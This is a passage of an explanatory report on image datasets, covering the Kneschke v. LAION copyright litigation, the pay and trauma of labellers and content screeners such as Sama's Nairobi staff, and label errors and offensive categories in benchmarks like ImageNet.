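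Kneschke sued over a download that LAION made before it published its links. LAION had to download a picture to check that it matched its text. In the second half of 2021, its software fetched a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" for any purpose, and named scraping as an example. Kneschke asked the court to forbid LAION to copy the photograph for AI training datasets, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. Pesch (2025) published a translation of much of the judgment.

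The courts agreed that the download was a copy and that LAION had no permission for it, so LAION needed an exception to copyright. German law, following a European Union directive, has two such exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital works to obtain information, particularly about patterns, trends and correlations.

| | General exception (Section 44b) | Research exception (Section 60d) |
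|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Anyone with lawful access to the work | Research organisations, including non-commercial ones such as universities |
| Can the owner refuse? | Yes, but for online works only in machine-readable form | No |
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Probably not available to LAION, but left open | Applies |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | Applies, because the agency's ban was not machine-readable | Applies |

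Kneschke argued that mining means uncovering information hidden in data, while AI training uses the creative content itself to make competing pictures. The Regional Court did not have to decide whether training is mining, because LAION had only compared pictures with their descriptions to see if they matched, and a match is a correlation in the ordinary sense of the word. The court also held that making a dataset is research if it is a step toward later knowledge, and that giving it away is non-commercial even when companies then use it.

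The agency's ban was written in ordinary English, which raised the question of whether ordinary language counts as machine-readable. LAION argued at the hearing that an opt-out needs a standard format, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Machine readable or not* (2024). It also argued that the agency could not have meant the ban as an opt-out from mining, because the words were on the site by January 2021, before the German rule took effect. The Regional Court suggested that ordinary language counts, at least by 2024, according to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The court left open whether it counted in 2021.

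The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), explains that the agency's ban counted as his own because he sold through the agency, but lacked the required form. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a law firm's summary, gives the court's reasoning. The law prescribes no format, but a program must be able to find and process the opt-out. The agency's ban never mentioned mining, so a program would have had to infer from the wording that mining was forbidden, and the court did not accept that programs could do this in 2021. LAION's own software could compare pictures with captions, but in the court's view that did not mean it could evaluate long terms of use.

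The court also held that Kneschke was owed no payment, because lawmakers had chosen not to require it for these uses, according to heise online's *AI Training*. (LAION's lawyer is also legal counsel to heise's publisher.) Commercial use of the dataset made no difference, since no company had a decisive influence over LAION.

The finding on the agency's ban may not help companies that scrape today. Language models can now read terms of service easily, so a ban in plain English is much more likely to count as machine-readable. This hardly matters for LAION, because an owner cannot opt out of the research exception.

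Kneschke appealed again, to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that mining requires analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called that comparison a textbook example of mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the court would have to consult the EU's Court of Justice if the European directive left questions open, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. A few days later, Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court seemed ready to do so. The court said at the hearing that it would announce its decision date later. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026, but that date may be provisional. If the judges refer the case, a final ruling could take a long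 time.

### Does the exception cover training?

The Federal Court's ruling will concern the making of a dataset, but most creators are more worried about the models. German courts have begun to treat the two separately. In a case over song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the general exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made while training the model (LG München I, 2025). OpenAI's appeal is pending. In 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an AI music company. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that Suno had scraped songs from YouTube by getting around the site's download restrictions, so it lacked the lawful access that the exception requires.

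Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, took a view more favourable to developers in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, which concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. He found the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. In his view, the mining exception usually covers training if the developer has lawful access to the works and has not, for example, taken them from pirate sites, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*. He also concluded that training does not conflict with the normal sale of works or unreasonably harm their owners, which is the harm Kneschke alleges. His opinion does not bind the court, but the court often follows such opinions.

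Two lawsuits against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion bear more directly on pictures. The photo agency Getty Images sued in London but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that Stable Diffusion is not an illegal copy of Getty's photographs, since the model does not store them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about early versions of the model that reproduced its watermarks. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued in California, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that their main copyright claims were plausible enough to proceed.

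American courts ask whether a use is "fair use", a flexible test with no list of permitted purposes. Lee and colleagues note that judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta deemed training on copyrighted work fair use, while claims that the companies had collected works from pirate sites remained in dispute. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic care a good deal about how a developer obtained its copies. Web-scraped pictures are legally safer than pirated books in this respect, because their owners or licensees usually put them on open pages themselves.

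### Should curators have to ask and pay?

Creators have a strong complaint about the rules. Kneschke's agency marked his picture and banned bots in plain words, but he still lost, partly because in 2021 nobody had agreed on what form a valid refusal should take. A creator has to discover the scraping, find the right form of refusal and repeat it on every site that shows the picture, while the curator only has to run a script. The agency displayed the preview to sell licences, and LAION copied it without buying one. The research exception makes this worse for creators. A non-profit can collect pictures without permission or payment, and companies can then use the list to train commercial image generators, as Stability AI and Midjourney did. If those generators produce cheap substitutes for stock photographs, the photographers have helped to train their competitors without pay.

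Defenders of open research also have a strong case. LAION analysed the pictures to learn whether they matched their captions, and it did not republish them. Nobody could ask the owners of billions of pictures, since Lee and colleagues found it extremely difficult to trace who owns an image online. If permission were required, it would be easiest to get for companies that can afford licences or that run platforms where users upload pictures under the company's terms, and those companies would keep their datasets closed. Kneschke could find his pictures because LAION had published its data, but a photographer whose work is in OpenAI's 400 million private pairs cannot search for it. A rule that penalised only public datasets would give curators a reason to keep theirs secret.

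Paying creators is difficult even at a low price per picture. Paying one cent for each of the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B would cost 58.5 million dollars, which a large AI company could afford but a small non-profit could not. A photographer with 1,000 pictures in the dataset would get 10 dollars. Creators could argue that stock agencies could bargain for them together, as GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, does in music. This could raise the price, but it would also raise the cost of open research unless researchers were exempt.

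The case for open research seems stronger the more the dataset serves research. Scholars who want to study what models learn from the web need data like LAION's, and a few cents' worth of copying per photographer is a small harm. The argument does not extend to a company that sells pictures made by a model trained on the same dataset. Such a company could be required to honour opt-outs and pay the people whose pictures it used, without closing the dataset to researchers. These rules would have to cover private datasets too, or companies would stop using the public ones.

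Of the four things creators want, credit is the easiest to provide when a photo file names its owner. Only about 2 percent of the pictures that Lee and colleagues could download had anything in the copyright field, but a curator could publish those entries beside the captions in the same table. This would let those owners find their work and let users see who claims it. It would not credit anyone for the pictures a model generates, because a generated picture seldom derives from one identifiable photograph.

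Imitation and replacement are the hardest harms to address through the dataset. Copyright protects particular works, not ideas, so a model that makes new pictures in an illustrator's general style may infringe nothing. Consent would not solve the problem either, because a generator trained only on licensed pictures could compete with Kneschke just as well as one trained on scraped pictures, provided that enough other photographers agreed to sell. Szpunar writes in his opinion that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of the consequences of AI. It does not address a photographer's loss of customers to a lawfully trained model.

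## The people who label and check the images

The people who sort and check pictures for datasets are paid by the task or by the hour. They don't own the pictures, so they can't sue over them as photographers can. Some decide which pictures belong in a category, while others draw boxes around objects or write captions. A smaller group screens pictures for abuse, so that a website can delete the abusive ones or a developer can train a filter to recognise them.

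### Labelling by the task

About 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet over several years, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Several workers voted on each picture, which multiplied the work.

*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), which describes a partial repeat of the labelling, reports that the original procedure showed each picture to ten workers. If that held for all 14.2 million pictures, the average worker made about 2,900 judgments, not counting those on candidate pictures that workers rejected. The repeat covered the contest's 1.28 million training pictures, and the researchers could afford only one worker per picture. That cost $24,000, and ten workers per picture would have cost $240,000.

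Locating objects takes more effort than confirming a category. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a dataset of everyday objects in their surroundings, required labels for more than 2.5 million individual objects, also collected through Mechanical Turk. Asking 91 yes-or-no questions about every picture would have cost too much, so workers first answered questions about broad groups, such as animals. Someone who saw no animals did not have to look for cats or dogs. Eight workers labelled each picture because any one of them might miss something, and together they found more of the objects than any single expert did.

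In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) argue that labellers have to interpret what they see, and that many researchers wrongly treat the work as mechanical.

### What Mechanical Turk pays

Buyers on Mechanical Turk pay a fixed price per task, so a worker's hourly wage depends on how long everything takes. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, measured it with a browser plug-in that workers installed to see their own hourly rates. The plug-in logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. For one of their measures, the researchers grouped tasks less than a minute apart into a session:

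hourly wage = total reward for the session / (time of last submission − time of first acceptance)

Suppose a worker accepts a 10-cent task at 9:00 and submits it at 9:03. She spends 50 seconds finding another 10-cent task and submits that one at 9:06. She has earned 20 cents in six minutes, or $2 an hour. If the search time were not counted, her rate would be $2.32. If she then spends four minutes on a third task and gives up, she earns nothing for it and her rate falls from $2 to $1.20.

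The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how the researchers treated gaps and overlapping tasks. Only 111 workers, about 4 percent, averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average buyer paid $11.58 an hour, but the buyers who paid least posted far more tasks.

Unpaid time explains part of the low pay. Excluding unpaid tasks, most of which workers had started and given up, raised the median rate per task from $2.54 to $3.31. Counting short pauses as work time had a smaller effect, lowering the median worker's wage from $2.11 to $1.99.

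These numbers describe the platform in general rather than ImageNet. Much of ImageNet's labelling was finished before the logging began, and the logged tasks included other work, such as transcription. Workers chose whether to install the plug-in, and the median user logged only about six hours of work. The American minimum wage is also a poor benchmark for pay in countries where living costs are much lower. The figures are about ten years old, and the more recent ones below cover labellers whom an outsourcing firm hires and pays a wage.

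### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, labelled data for Google, Meta and Microsoft and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes two kinds of work that Sama did for OpenAI.

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images and billed OpenAI $787.50, or about 56 cents each. The billing document listed some images under OpenAI's category "C4", meaning child sexual abuse. Others showed rape, bestiality, or graphic death and injury. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began, and that Sama then ended the pilot and cancelled its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 images and had not opened the files,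 so it could not confirm what they contained.

Much more is known about the text labelling, which began in November 2021. About three dozen workers read passages describing sexual abuse, hate and violence so that OpenAI could train a detector for such material. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama disputed much of what the workers reported.

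| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said this also covered its buildings, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The lowest-paid labellers may have earned less than the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was then $1.52 an hour, though the figure for their pay is after tax.

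Most evidence of harm from images comes from Sama's other big contract, moderating Facebook, where its staff viewed pictures and videos of executions, rape and child abuse. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a moderator who began seeing his friends' faces in the shadows after a few weeks. In a 2024 lawsuit, 140 former moderators alleged severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026).

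Interviews and lawsuits cannot show how common such injuries are, because people who suffered are more likely to come forward. Still, the accounts of workers on separate contracts agree with one another. Moderators see the same kinds of pictures as people who screen datasets, though they do not build datasets themselves.

### Unions, lawsuits and a treaty

Richard Mathenge joined Sama to mark people and vehicles in images for self-driving cars. TheWrap reported that when that project ended, Sama moved him to labeling text for OpenAI, a job he said paid about $1 an hour. Mathenge's documentary *Data Workers Organizing* traces the African Content Moderators Union, formed in 2023, to conditions at Sama. Former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's Parliament for stronger protections, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*.

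A case brought by 184 former moderators was still before Kenya's labour court in April 2026, after the judges postponed their ruling again in February, Tech-ish reported. Another 30 sued Meta and Sama in 2026 for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). That year, a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers in general may join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

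Sama left content moderation in 2023 to concentrate on labelling images and video. In April 2026 Meta ended a labelling contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November Sama was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

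The liquidation may leave the moderators little to collect from Sama, so Meta's responsibility matters more, although Meta never formally employed them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, has since called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted the Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Historic victory for platform workers* calls it the first binding international standard for such work. B.T.'s *Global aftale skal sikre millioner i digitale job* (2026) explains that member countries still have to turn it into national law, and describes the platform economy as a market in which digital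 platforms connect users with businesses. Mechanical Turk seems to fit that description, but Sama's screeners probably fall outside it because Sama hired them as its own staff.

### Does scraping remove exploited labour?

Using labels that already exist spares people the dull work of labeling billions of pictures for $2 an hour, as defenders of scraped datasets can argue, but it also gives those people no income. At the price in *Neglected Free Lunch*, one judgment on each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs would cost about $110 million, and ten per pair would cost $1.1 billion. LAION could never have hired the workers to do this.

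Shop owners, teachers and bakery staff wrote the alt text that serves as labels, and curators paid neither them nor the photographers. Calling these writers exploited labour seems too strong in most cases. The bakery wrote its alt text for blind visitors and search engines, got the benefit it wanted, and spent no extra time when LAION copied the words. Any complaint it has is about permission, whereas a labeller who earns $2 for an hour of tasks has a stronger complaint about pay.

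The argument fails for screening, because automatic filters depend on human labels. Perrigo explains that OpenAI had trained an earlier model on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, far more than people could check by hand. To build an automatic filter, it needed labelled examples of the worst material, and Sama's labellers had to read them. Filters for pictures also depend on human labels. DataComp tested its filter on hand-labelled pictures, and hash lists exist because staff at child-protection organisations have looked at images of abuse.

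Scraping therefore changes who looks at the pictures and what they see. ImageNet workers saw mostly dogs, cars and kitchen appliances, while screeners see the small share of pictures that software or users have flagged, so much more of what they see is disturbing. Far fewer people do this work, but each bears more of the harm.

Auditors also look through the images after a dataset is released. Five volunteers labelled about 7,000 shortlisted ImageNet pictures by hand for Prabhu and Birhane, and the LAION-400M auditors came across rape scenes. The artist Everest Pipkin spent hundreds of hours watching all of *Moments in Time*, a video dataset from MIT. According to Paullada and colleagues, Pipkin pointed out that a dataset's curators may know its contents less well than the people they pay to label it. The effects of this work on auditors seem less well documented than the effects of moderation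 on moderators. Auditors can usually choose their subject and stop when they like, while moderators who need the income often cannot. But a volunteer may have no employer to provide counselling.

### Can the work be fair?

Sama's defenders have better evidence than the company's end suggests. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Training plus a referral to a job at Sama raised monthly earnings by 37 percent overall and by 60 percent among women, and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points. Training without the referral brought no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years, so the benefit came from the job. Vota (2026) sets out these results in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* and considers the trial the test the industry needed.

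Pay at Sama's centre was about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. The gap between this and the lower pay in Perrigo's account may be smaller than it looks. At nine hours a day for 22 days a month, $301 comes to $1.52 an hour, the same as the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist. Kenya has no single minimum wage, and the trial presumably used a lower one for its comparison. The trial also measured earnings across all jobs at the centre. It supports the view that labelling can improve poor people's lives, but does not show that screening abuse can be made safe.

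OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that Sama's workers could have one-to-one counselling and opt out without penalty, that Sama limited their exposure to explicit content, and that only specially trained staff handled sensitive material. These terms suggest that fair screening would require informed choice, limits on exposure, and support. It would also require decent pay.

Informed choice is the hardest to secure. Workers need to know what they will see before they accept the work, and to be able to refuse it without losing money. On the text project, the most junior labellers earned a basic $170 a month plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, so moving to ordinary work cut their income by nearly 30 percent. Paying more for harmful work seems right, but it makes the work harder to refuse. An employer could reduce this pressure by continuing the bonus for some months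 after a worker asks to move.

Support for workers and limits on their exposure depend on each other. The four workers said that counselling was rare because managers wanted more output. A firm that sets a daily quota should therefore count counselling as working time and lower the quota to match. The client would have to pay more per picture, and could check the terms itself instead of relying on the contractor's assurances.

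Simply stopping the work does not meet these conditions either. When Sama's managers told the workers on the OpenAI team that they did not want to expose them to such content again, the workers replied that they needed the job to provide for their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects and some lost their jobs. Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills lose their jobs at once, as they did in April 2026. A fair contract would also need to provide a notice period or severance pay when the client leaves.

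## Wrong labels, offensive categories and skewed samples

ImageNet's makers had a sample of their labels checked and reported that 99.7 percent were correct. Later researchers gave labelers more time and more answers to choose from, and concluded that about 12 percent of the labels on its most-used test images are wrong. Critics of image datasets often treat such errors and three other faults as one problem, though each needs a different fix.

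| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label: it names something the picture does not show | A suspension bridge labelled "pier" | Correct the label |
| Several right labels: the recorded one is true but incomplete | A desk with a keyboard and a phone, labelled only "computer mouse" | Accept any right answer |
| Category that should not exist, however well the pictures match it | A slur used as the name for a group of people's photographs | Delete the category |
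| Skewed sample: the labels may be right, but much of the world is missing | Pictures of houses, hardly any of them in Africa | Collect other pictures |

### Errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten popular test sets of pictures, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used models to pick out suspects. Their method, confident learning, needs a model that has not trained on the example in question and that gives a probability for every category. From these probabilities it estimates how often labellers confused each category with each other one, and so how many labels are probably wrong. It then flags that many examples, starting with the lowest margins:

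margin = probability of the recorded label − highest probability of any other label

If an image is labeled "tiger" and the model assigns a probability of 5 percent to tiger and 90 percent to cheetah, the margin is −0.85, and the image will be among the first suspected of being mislabeled.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each suspected label error and chose the recorded label, the model's guess, both or neither. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded label alone. For the two largest sets, workers reviewed only a random sample of the suspected errors.

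| Test set | Contents | Suspects checked | Errors confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 categories | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
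| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average is about 3.3 percent. For ImageNet the researchers used the contest's 50,000 pictures for checking progress, as most later work does.

These rates are too high in one way, but they are also too low because the workers saw only the pictures that the method had flagged. To find out what it had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, about half of them unflagged, and spent 67 seconds on each judgement, compared with the workers' 5. They found label problems in 16 percent of the unflagged pictures, which would bring ImageNet's total close to 20 percent.

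But the count of errors includes pictures with several right labels. Of the 2,916 confirmed ImageNet errors, the workers preferred another label for 1,428 pictures, found neither label correct for 293, found both correct for 597, and reached no majority for 598. The experts' 16 percent also includes 9 percentage points for pictures that showed both things. Weighted by the shares of flagged and unflagged pictures, the experts' results suggest that roughly 9 percent of the labels were wrong and a similar share were right but incomplete.

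### Relabelling ImageNet

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, traced many of the labelling faults to asking workers whether a single proposed label fit an image. A worker shown a school bus and the label "passenger car" may well click yes, but would choose "school bus" if offered both. Some categories are also duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so workers could not tell them apart.

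The researchers therefore let people choose from several possible labels. Six models, selected from 19, proposed labels for each picture. Where all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it, which left 24,889 pictures for people to check. Five raters saw each of these pictures with up to eight proposed labels and answered yes, no or maybe to each label. A statistical method then combined the answers, giving more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 because none of their proposed labels was accepted.

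Under the new score, called ReaL accuracy, a model's top answer is correct if it matches any of the accepted labels. The original ImageNet labels scored 90.02 percent. Two models scored 90.55 and 90.54 percent, so they agreed with the raters slightly more often than the original labels did.

Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels also went with about 0.86 of a point on the new ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. The category "desktop computer" helps to explain the drop. Most of its pictures also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that picked one of the right labels at random would match ImageNet's choice about 30 percent of the time. The best models matched it 71 percent of the time because they had learned which of several right answers ImageNet tends to record, which is of no use outside the test.

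*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) also asked people to choose among labels for 10,000 of the pictures. In the most thorough attempt, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators, who worked through related categories in groups and drew a box around every ImageNet object that stands out at first sight. Their labels, called ReImageNet, sort the 50,000 pictures as follows.

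| What the annotators found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet category present, and the original label names it | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several categories present, and the original label names one of them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| The original label names none of the categories present | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| No ImageNet category present | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last two rows make up the 12 percent of wrong labels. Only 57 percent of the pictures suit a test with a single right answer.

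The new labels may also be wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier relabelling of 625 categories, in which annotators rechecked difficult pictures where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them. According to Volkov and colleagues, they accepted the model's answer in about half the cases. All seven ReImageNet annotators were European, and the team acknowledges that they may have misjudged unfamiliar things such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Middle East. ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of the pictures, so the 12 percent figure is uncertain by several points.

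### When errors change the winner

Wrong labels lower every model's score, but developers mostly care about which model scores highest, and wrong labels can change that too. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pictures, 60 are mislabelled.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 940 sound pictures | 752 | 761 |
| Wrong labels repeated on the other 60 | 30 | 12 |
| **Score on the original labels** | **78.2%** | **77.3%** |
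| Right answers on the 60 after correction | 24 | 40 |
| **Score on the corrected labels** | **77.6%** | **80.1%** |

Model A wins the original test because it repeats more of the labelling mistakes. It learned the labellers' habits from its training pictures, which the same people had labelled in the same way. The change in ranking also depends on the two models being close. B gets only 9 more of the correctly labelled pictures right, while A repeats 18 more of the wrong labels. Deleting the 60 mislabelled pictures would also have put B ahead, by 81.0 to 80.0 percent.

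Something similar happens with real models. On the original ImageNet labels, EfficientNetV2, which learned from labelled pictures, beat SigLIP2-g, which learned from image-text pairs, by 87.1 to 86.7 percent. On the ReImageNet labels, SigLIP2-g won by 89.0 to 88.2 percent. General-purpose chatbots gained most from the corrected labels. The gap between GPT-5.4 and the best model in that comparison shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7.

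Northcutt and colleagues found that the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed when they removed or corrected mislabelled test pictures. The order almost reversed on the mislabelled pictures alone, where the large NASNet fell from 1st place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. These pictures made up only 2.9 percent of the corrected test, too few to change the overall ranking much. The researchers estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share reached 9 percent.

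The reversal is probably smaller than it looks. ResNet-50's predictions determined which labels were suspected of being wrong, and every corrected label was the one its probabilities suggested. This favours models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself rose to 2nd place. The experiment is stronger evidence that large models repeat labelling mistakes than that small models are a better choice.

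Label errors changed the ranking of models on POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 photographs from the COCO dataset, and takes its answers from COCO's labels. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the answers with two labellers and found that 9.3 percent of the "yes" answers were wrong, against 1.7 percent of the "no" answers. COCO had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Once *RePOPE* corrected the wrong answers and dropped the ambiguous questions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st to 10th of 17 models, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to 2nd.

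The errors mattered more here because they were mostly wrong "yes" answers, which favor a model that answers yes too readily. InternVL2.5-26B answered yes to 54 percent of the questions and the larger model to 44 percent. The scores were also close, with only 4.4 points between the first and last models.

Benchmarks built to be hard can collect mislabelled pictures, because their makers often keep only the pictures that current models get wrong, and a model is also marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet pictures and found 1,892 that all of them missed. Of those with a clear verdict from ReImageNet, 61 percent had a wrong label, against 11.1 percent of the whole set. Only 11 percent were correctly labelled pictures of one object that no model recognised, which is what the maker of a hard test wants.

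ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from pictures that models failed on, takes half its pictures from ImageNet, and 32 percent of those have no correct answer in its key. Its makers had estimated 14.7 percent for the whole benchmark. ImageNet-A also started from pictures that models failed on, but people then selected clear photographs of single objects. About 10 percent of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, so this check probably helped. Rankings on ImageNet-Hard changed little when the answers for its ImageNet pictures were corrected, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

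An answer key can also leave out acceptable answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to review answers that automatic marking had rejected in tests where models answer questions about pictures. On the ST-VQA test, the language model accepted 28 to 48 percent of the rejected answers, which raised scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The models' ranking barely changed because the marking was too strict for all of them.

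Scores therefore mislead more often than rankings do, but a lead of a point or two on an unchecked benchmark is still weak evidence that one model is better. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) says that checks are rare because each one needs its own budget for labelling and computing, and proposes using the answers models have already given to find suspect questions.

### ImageNet's person categories

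Correcting labels assumes that the categories themselves are sound. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, and 2,832 of them describe people. The contest's 1,000 categories include only three of these (scuba diver, bridegroom and ballplayer), so they hardly affect the tests above. In the full dataset, the person categories cover about 8 percent of the images.

The team that built ImageNet in 2009 removed every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many slurs had no such warning. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, some of whom had helped build ImageNet, therefore asked 12 graduate students to review all 2,832 ImageNet categories that describe people. The students marked a category as offensive if the word was an insult in itself, such as a racial slur, and as sensitive if the word was not an insult but could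 hurt people when applied wrongly, such as a word for a religion, nationality or sexual orientation.

The students judged 1,593 categories, containing about 600,000 images, to be offensive or sensitive. The list includes many terms that aren't slurs, such as "orphan", "theist" and "Anglo-Saxon", because the students were told to reject any category they had doubts about. Other reviewers would have drawn the line elsewhere, but rejecting too many categories does little harm when nobody needs a program to recognise them.

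A separate problem is that many of the remaining 1,239 categories cannot be seen in a picture. "Philanthropist" is not offensive, but nothing in a photograph shows that someone gives money away. Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each word brings an image to mind. "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more, and they contain about 134,000 images, roughly one in nine of those in the person categories.

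An offensive category wrongs people even if it is easy to recognize in a picture, while a category with no particular look does harm through the pictures collected for it. A search engine still returns results for such a category, usually the most distinctive pictures it has. A search for "Bahamian", for instance, finds people in traditional costume. Labellers tend to accept these pictures, and a model trained on them learns to treat the costume as the sign of the nationality.

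A classifier can be accurate on a category that is unsound. When the researchers trained one on 143 of the categories, it was 89 percent accurate on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed old artefacts, which are easy to tell from photographs of people.

The rating is an imperfect measure of visibility. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing in a photograph marks a woman as a daughter except that she is female. The workers rated whether a word suggests a picture, so a high rating does not mean that a photograph can show the label is correct. There may therefore be fewer than 158 sound categories.

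### Slurs in Tiny Images

Tiny Images also drew its categories from WordNet. In 2020, Prabhu and Birhane found slurs among them, including the N-word, each used to label unchecked image search results. The dataset's creators had estimated that 23 percent of its pictures, about 18 million, contain people, though only a small part of those would be under offensive words. The creators withdrew the dataset after the press reported the findings.

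Relabelling the images could not have fixed the offensive categories. A slur used as a label abuses the person pictured even if they belong to the group it insults, which makes the label accurate in the dictionary sense, and if they don't belong to that group, the label is also wrong.

The problem extended to other datasets that reused the same vocabulary. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 rejected categories, including "bad person" and "orphan", in Tencent ML-Images, a dataset of 18 million pictures.

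### Who and what is missing

A skewed sample is harder to detect than a slur because the problem is missing pictures. Web pictures rarely record where someone took them, so Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, inferred the country from captions. They took English captions containing one of 20 common words, such as "house" or "flag", from three datasets: Re-LAION, a 1.4-billion-pair selection from CommonPool, and Conceptual Captions. A language model picked out place names, looked them up in a geographical database and chose the most likely country, which helped with names such as Cambridge that occur in both Britain and the United States. The team then discarded pictures that did not show the named object.

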